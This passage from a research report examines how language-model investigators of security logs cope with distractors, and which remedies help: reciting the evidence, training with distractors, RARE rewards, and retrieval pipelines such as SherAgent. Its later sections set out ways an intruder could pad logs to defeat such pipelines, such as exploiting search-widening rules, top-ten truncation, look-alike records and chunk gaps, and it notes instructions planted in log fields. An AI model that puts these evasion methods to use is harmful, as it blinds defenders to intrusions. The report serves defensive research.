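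Repetitive records also compress well. The preprocessing that Anand and colleagues used shrank their largest recording from 1,782,760 lines to 3,189, a factor of about 560, but shrank one of the smallest only from 238 lines to 68. Many near-identical records might therefore add very little to what the model reads. These were ordinary recordings, however, and more varied padding would compress less.

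An investigator that searches the log can ignore most padding. Li and colleagues' system looks up the program, file or connection in an alert, follows the most relevant results and repeats. From much larger logs, it examined an average of about 136 items per case and kept 14. A million records about unrelated programs would not appear in such searches. This agrees with the APTInvestBench tests, where GPT-6-Astra investigated large logs without citing any harmless records.

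Searching gives less protection against padding that shares a name, a folder or a time with the attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no reliable way to adjust when a query returns too much noise, such as redundant system logs. According to *HIDBench* (2026), even windows cut around known attacks contain many benign events that obscure the malicious ones. Padding is therefore most likely to work when it shares these details with the attack, but such padding is also the most likely to lead an investigator to the attack.

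### Has anyone tried it?

Published tests of language-model investigators have so far covered kinds of interference other than padding. Anand and colleagues state that their benchmark includes no attacks designed to evade language models. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) tested how well an agent finds attacks on energy systems when log lines are missing, the text is corrupted or the log is truncated. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) changed the text of threat logs. With 10% of the input altered, random insertions and deletions of characters lowered performance by less than 5%, while paraphrases that shifted the meaning lowered it much more. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* planted instructions in log fields.

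*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that a 2026 survey of anti-forensics found no work aimed at AI investigators, and addresses part of that gap by studying planted instructions. There also seems to be no public report of an intruder padding logs to mislead a language model, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. If padding worked, the victim might see only an investigation that found no intrusion, or a long list of alarms that nobody had time to check.

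## What makes models and investigations more robust to irrelevant material?

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant material has helped only a little, while training small models on examples with distractors has helped more. For security logs, the most promising results come from systems that search and condense the log before a model reads it, though researchers have tested those systems only under ordinary noise.

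### Instructions, worked examples and votes

Shi and colleagues tried three simple remedies on GSM-IC, their 2023 arithmetic test. One was to tell the model that it could ignore irrelevant information, which recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy that code-davinci-002 had lost.

Another remedy was to put a distractor into the solved example. In a problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples, the researchers added that Liz has 4 peaches and left the solution unchanged. They report that this consistently raised accuracy, though similar examples didn't help two of the models in *GSM-Symbolic*.

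The researchers also used self-consistency, which means sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. This improved accuracy with every style of prompt. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of 20 solutions was right, but the vote can be less accurate than that, because the right answer may not be the most common one. An investigator of a new intrusion usually has no independent way to pick it out. A vote among different models has a similar limit, because the models in AuditBench shared more false alarms than chance would predict.

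Later methods made the model handle irrelevant material in a separate step. *System 2 Attention* (2023) had a model rewrite the input without the irrelevant parts, then answer from the rewritten version. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (2024) had the model identify the irrelevant conditions in a problem before solving it. Both methods rely on the model to judge relevance correctly in that step. If the rewritten version leaves out a necessary fact, the model can't recover it when it answers.

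More recently, Lee and colleagues found that a prompt designed for working with large collections of documents usually brought reasoning models little or no benefit when distractors were present. They tested three models with three kinds of distractor, and in eight of the nine comparisons the prompt's effect ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 6.3. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose ordinary average with hard negatives rose from 26.8 to 33.2.

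The researchers also tried three methods that automatically revise the prompt or keep notes for the model, and again found little benefit. These methods sometimes removed information the task required. They also use a language model to clean up the input, and the noise can mislead that model too. Some instructions might still work, but a defender shouldn't count on one.

### Reciting the evidence before solving

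Du and colleagues propose a remedy for the losses they measured with long filler. They ask the model to copy out all the relevant information, then start a new conversation that contains only the copied text and the question. This removes the filler from the model's input before it solves the problem.

The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K with essays as filler.

| Tokens of filler | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
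|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Recite, then solve | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

Reciting raised accuracy by 31.2 points with the most filler and by 5.6 points with none, though Mistral's score without filler varied by about that much between experiments.

The gains were much smaller for GPT-4o on RULER, a test with questions about long collections of documents. On the harder of two sets of questions, reciting added 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens, 4.0 at 32,000 and 2.2 at 128,000. On the easier set, it added 1.8 points at 4,000 tokens and nothing at 128,000. If reciting works by removing filler, it should help most with the longest inputs. GPT-4o may have missed more of the evidence in those inputs, which would cancel part of the benefit.

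Reciting can only help if the model finds the evidence. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and they left the small open models out of the RULER results because failed searches had made those models score lower when reciting than when answering directly. In a log, a record that looks ordinary until someone pairs it with another is the kind a model would fail to copy. One practical advantage of reciting is that a simple program can check that every recited record appears in the log word for word.

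### Training with strong distractors

Yang and colleagues also used GSM-DC, their test with controlled numbers of distractors, to study training. They trained five versions of Llama-3.2-1B on problems with up to 15 steps, varying only the distractors. The table shows how often each version got every step right.

| Distractors in training | Distracting problems, up to 15 steps | Distracting problems, 16 to 22 steps | Clean problems, up to 15 steps |
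|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% |
| Light | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% |
| Heavy | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Training with heavy distraction gave the best results in every test and didn't hurt performance on clean problems. Light and medium distraction helped with shorter problems that contained distractors, but made the model worse at clean problems and at longer ones with distractors. It isn't clear why. Weak distractors may be worse than none for some purposes, or the training runs may have differed by chance.

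The same program generated the distractors for training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to recognize that program's sentences. No version did well on problems longer than those it had trained on. We can't conclude from these results that training on one kind of irrelevant log record would protect a model against another kind.

Yang and colleagues then added a second model that scores partial solutions. At each step, the first model proposes several ways to continue, and the search keeps those with the highest scores. To train the scoring model to give flawed solutions lower scores, the researchers inserted irrelevant quantities and arithmetic errors into some of its training solutions.

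The search raised the accuracy of the heavily trained version from 78.0% to 79.5% on shorter problems and from 18.6% to 24.2% on longer ones. The version trained without distractors improved only from 35.9% to 36.4% on the shorter problems, so the scoring model did not make up for training without distractors. A scoring model for investigations would also be harder to build, because no program can generate unlimited real intrusions with known solutions.

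### Rewarding the model for finding the source

Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of training on larger models. In fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers the researchers supply. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

The researchers' method, RARE, adds a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the reasoning. A judge model compares that passage with a reference. A model that guesses correctly without using the source therefore receives a lower reward than one that finds the useful information.

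The table shows harmonic means over the eleven tests.

| Model and distractor | Untreated | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 (printed as 55.5) |
| Qwen3-4B, random conversation | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
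| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random conversation | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negative | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random conversation | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negative | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The paper's most impressive figure, 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with RARE against random documents, is almost certainly a mistake. The eleven scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.6 and an ordinary mean of 51.0. The printed figure makes RARE seem much less helpful against hard negatives than against random documents. Replacing it with 44.6 reduces the gain over the untreated model on random documents from 19.8 points to 8.9, almost the same as the 8.8-point gain on hard negatives.

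Even the corrected figure depends heavily on one test. Qwen3-4B scored 15.9 on a set of logic problems after training with the simple reward and 33.4 after training with RARE. Without that difference, RARE's advantage over the simple reward would shrink from 6.5 points to about 1.

Fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine rows. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases skills a model already had. Reinforcement learning usually helped, but the largest of the three models gained only 1.1 to 2.8 points with RARE. If that pattern continues, the strongest current models may gain very little.

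It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from robustness. The table covers only noisy questions, and a model that got better at mathematics would score higher on those too. Comparing the two rewards avoids most of this problem, since both versions had the same kind of training. RARE scored higher in every row, by 0.2 to 6.5 points.

To apply RARE to logs, researchers would need cases labeled with the records that prove each conclusion. APTInvestBench, the benchmark with reconstructed intrusions, already has these labels, but nobody seems to have used them for training.

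### Searching before reading

An investigator can also avoid most irrelevant records by not giving them to the model. SherAgent, the system that Li and colleagues built with a large internet company, works backwards from an alert in a loop:

1. The model fills in a prepared database query with details such as a file name and a time range. The templates leave out fields that an investigator doesn't need.
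2. From the results, the model keeps at most three events that could advance the investigation.
3. The system adds these events to a tree that records what it has already examined. The model then checks whether each new event really connects to the rest and removes those that don't.
4. If the evidence meets a written condition for success, such as a link between the file and its download address, the investigation ends. Otherwise the model chooses another branch.

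When a query returns nothing, SherAgent widens it, for example by dropping the file extension or searching the whole folder.

On 175 cases that analysts could solve by hand, SherAgent identified how the attack had begun 92.2% of the time. The company's earlier system, which let the same model write its own queries, did so 61.1% of the time. With three other models, SherAgent scored between 85.1% and 91.4%, while the earlier system scored no higher than 61.1%. At least among these four models, the procedure affected accuracy more than the choice of model did.

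Removing noise accounts for only part of the improvement. Li and colleagues chose 125 of the 175 cases because records were missing, and SherAgent's flexible queries also help with missing records. The other 50 cases had complete logs, so they are better evidence of the effect of removing noise. SherAgent solved 99% of them and the earlier system solved 77%, averaged over three runs. The earlier system examined roughly 600 items per case, more than four times as many as SherAgent.

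*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that condenses the log before searching it. Fixed queries pick out events such as intrusion alerts, logins and downloads, and replace them with summary counts. In one case with 3,694 events, one summary lists malware alerts for one network address, a second shows 11 logins from that address by the user shutchenson, and a third shows the same address fetching a script four times. A model can use the shared address to connect the three. For each question, the system retrieves the seven most similar summaries, and the model must name the ones it used.

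Across 17 malware cases, Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of the reference answers and GPT-5.2 found 68%. With only one summary per question, Claude found 39%. Doubling the number of summaries from seven to fourteen didn't improve Claude's score further, and five of the eight models did slightly worse.

In one case, Cadet and colleagues also tested the models on raw log records instead of summaries. Claude's score fell from 100% to 50%. Only the first 158 records fit into the input, and the traces of the attacker's servers came later, so the drop isn't evidence of distraction.

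The 94% may also be an overestimate, because the researchers developed the queries for the kinds of attack in the test and checked them against known attack data. An unfamiliar attack may leave traces that none of the queries find.

### One padded log, step by step

An invented example shows how these measures could work together. An alert reports that a Python process contacted a known malicious address. The machine's log for that hour contains 200,000 records, six of which record the attack itself. The intruder downloaded an archive, extracted a text file from it, renamed the file sync.py and ran it. The script then contacted the address and read a customer list. To hide these steps, the intruder created, read and deleted 50,000 small numbered files in the download folder, which added 150,000 records.

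1. The system asks for all records of the Python process and gets 15. They include the start of sync.py, the connection and the reading of the customer list. None of the padding appears, because a different process produced it.
2. The system asks who created sync.py and gets no result, because the file had another name at first. It widens the search to the whole download folder and gets 150,300 records. Three of these are the download, the extraction and the renaming, and 297 are ordinary.
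3. The database replaces the numbers in the file names with a blank and counts the records that are now identical. The padding becomes three lines, each with a count of 50,000. The other 300 records differ from one another and stay as they are.
4. The 303 lines fit into one chunk of 400. Without the previous step, there would have been 376 chunks.
5. The model copies out the records that seem relevant. A new call, which contains only these records and the question, produces the conclusion.
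6. Each statement in the report must cite record numbers. A program checks that the records exist and contain the names in the statement, and an analyst then reads the cited records.

The intruder's 150,000 records have cost the investigation almost nothing. The three large counts may even draw the analyst's attention to the intruder.

### An intruder who knows the pipeline

The example works so well because the padding is uniform and the intruder doesn't know how the system searches. In one of SherAgent's real cases, ordinary files made the second step fail. SherAgent couldn't find the source of a script, so it widened the search to the folder. Many temporary files there obscured the relevant records, and SherAgent never found the original archive. Nothing suggests that anyone put the files there to mislead it, but an intruder who knew the rule for widening a search could add such files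 deliberately.

The order of the steps also matters. If the database picked 10,000 records at random before collapsing them, each of the three remaining attack records would have only a 7% chance of being picked. Collapsing first avoids this, but limiting the number of collapsed lines causes a similar problem. One query by Cadet and colleagues kept only the ten most frequent entries in each list, and silently dropped an attacker's eleventh server.

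If a list shows only the ten most frequent entries, an intruder could push a rare entry off it by making ten others more frequent. Listing the rarest entries first would prevent that, but an intruder could easily flood the list with thousands of unique records. A safer design might show both the most common and the rarest entries, along with the number left out.

Collapsing can also hide the evidence. If the intruder had given the archive a numbered name like the padding files, its creation could have disappeared into a count of 50,001. Someone who opened 100 of those records at random would have a 0.2% chance of seeing the right one. Grouping records by process and user account as well as by name makes the archive harder to hide, unless the intruder uses the same process and account for everything. But each added field also produces more lines for the model to read. Condensing logs may also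 cause false alarms when there is no intruder, since the Gemini models raised many more of them on AuditBench's compact format.

A similarity search can fail in a different way, when look-alike material crowds out the evidence. If the search returns seven chunks, it misses the evidence whenever seven others score higher. Returning fourteen would force the intruder to produce twice as many look-alikes, but could make some models less accurate. Sparse attention carries the same risk inside the model, which can keep tokens that resemble the evidence instead of the evidence itself.

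The system by Cadet and colleagues is partly protected from irrelevant records because its queries determine which summaries exist. Extra records would mostly change the counts in a summary rather than create a new one. Still, a single query can account for several of the seven chunks the system retrieves. In one published example, where a model had to identify the attacker's servers, three of the seven came from the query about suspicious certificates.

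SherAgent's choice of three events per query could fail in the same way. In the cases it solved, the right event was its first choice 95.4% of the time and always among its top three. But a system that discards the right event will usually fail to solve the case, so figures from solved cases alone are weak evidence that SherAgent rarely discards it.

Small chunks are easier to check, but they can separate records that prove something only in combination. If two records are d lines apart and each chunk has c lines, a chunk boundary falls between them with probability

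d / c,

as long as d is no greater than c. For records 40 lines apart and chunks of 400 lines, this is 10%. An intruder who adds 360 lines between the two records makes the separation certain. Overlapping chunks would help only if the overlap is longer than the gap. Grouping records by file or process before dividing them is more robust, because padding from other processes then can't increase the distance.

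### What citations can and cannot catch

Requiring every conclusion to cite records guards mainly against invented evidence. Li and colleagues tested SherAgent and the company's earlier system on 25 cases that nobody could solve from the surviving logs. In three runs, the earlier system claimed success in 22, 18 and 17 cases, and SherAgent in 3, 2 and 2. The researchers chose these cases because the earlier system had already wrongly claimed to solve them, so the gap is larger than it would be on a random sample. SherAgent's written conditions for success probably still explain part of the gap.

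The citations must be specific to be useful. The models in Cadet and colleagues' system cite summaries, and a single summary can cover thousands of events. An analyst who doubts a count would have to check the original records, so the system should keep a link to them.

A program can confirm that a cited record exists and contains a certain file name, but not that the record is part of the attack. For example, a model can mistake an administrator's login for the intruder's and cite a genuine record of it. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a report of no intrusion has no records of an attack to cite. Such a report should at least list the searches, how many records each returned, and how many of those the model read. An analyst could then distinguish a search that found nothing from one that returned 150,000 records, of which the model read only 400.

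Repeating an investigation can also reveal unreliable results. SherAgent gave identical results in all three runs for 88.5% of cases, and Li and colleagues attribute most of the differences to noise in the query results. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that a result is correct. If SherAgent's failures had been independent across runs, all three runs would have succeeded in only about 78% of cases. The higher agreement suggests that SherAgent tends to fail on the same cases each time, so a majority vote would leave many of its errors uncorrected.

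### Ordinary noise and deliberate padding

None of these results shows how well a remedy holds up against someone trying to defeat it. Researchers deliberately added the distractors in GSM-IC, GSM-DC, NoisyBench and the experiments by Du and colleagues, but they didn't use security logs or adapt the distractors to the remedy. SherAgent and the system by Cadet and colleagues worked on security logs with ordinary noise. In daily use, more than 96% of 980 spot-checked SherAgent investigations were correct, but nothing indicates that any attackers in those cases knew how it worked.

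Li and colleagues say an intruder could attack SherAgent by putting misleading text into a command line or disguising what a command does. As defences, they suggest removing the parts of a command that have no function and comparing each record with the rest of the investigation. They tested neither the attacks nor the defences, and they don't discuss padding as an attack. Ndichu and colleagues used logs in their padding test, but not a language-model investigator.

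A proper test would start with cases that a pipeline already solves. People who know how the pipeline works would then add harmless records aimed at one of its steps at a time, such as a folder full of temporary files or a set of look-alike logins. For comparison, other copies of the same log would contain an equal number of records about unrelated programs. Cadet and colleagues have released their code, and Li and colleagues offer a simplified version of SherAgent with synthetic logs, so outside researchers may not have to build a pipeline from scratch.
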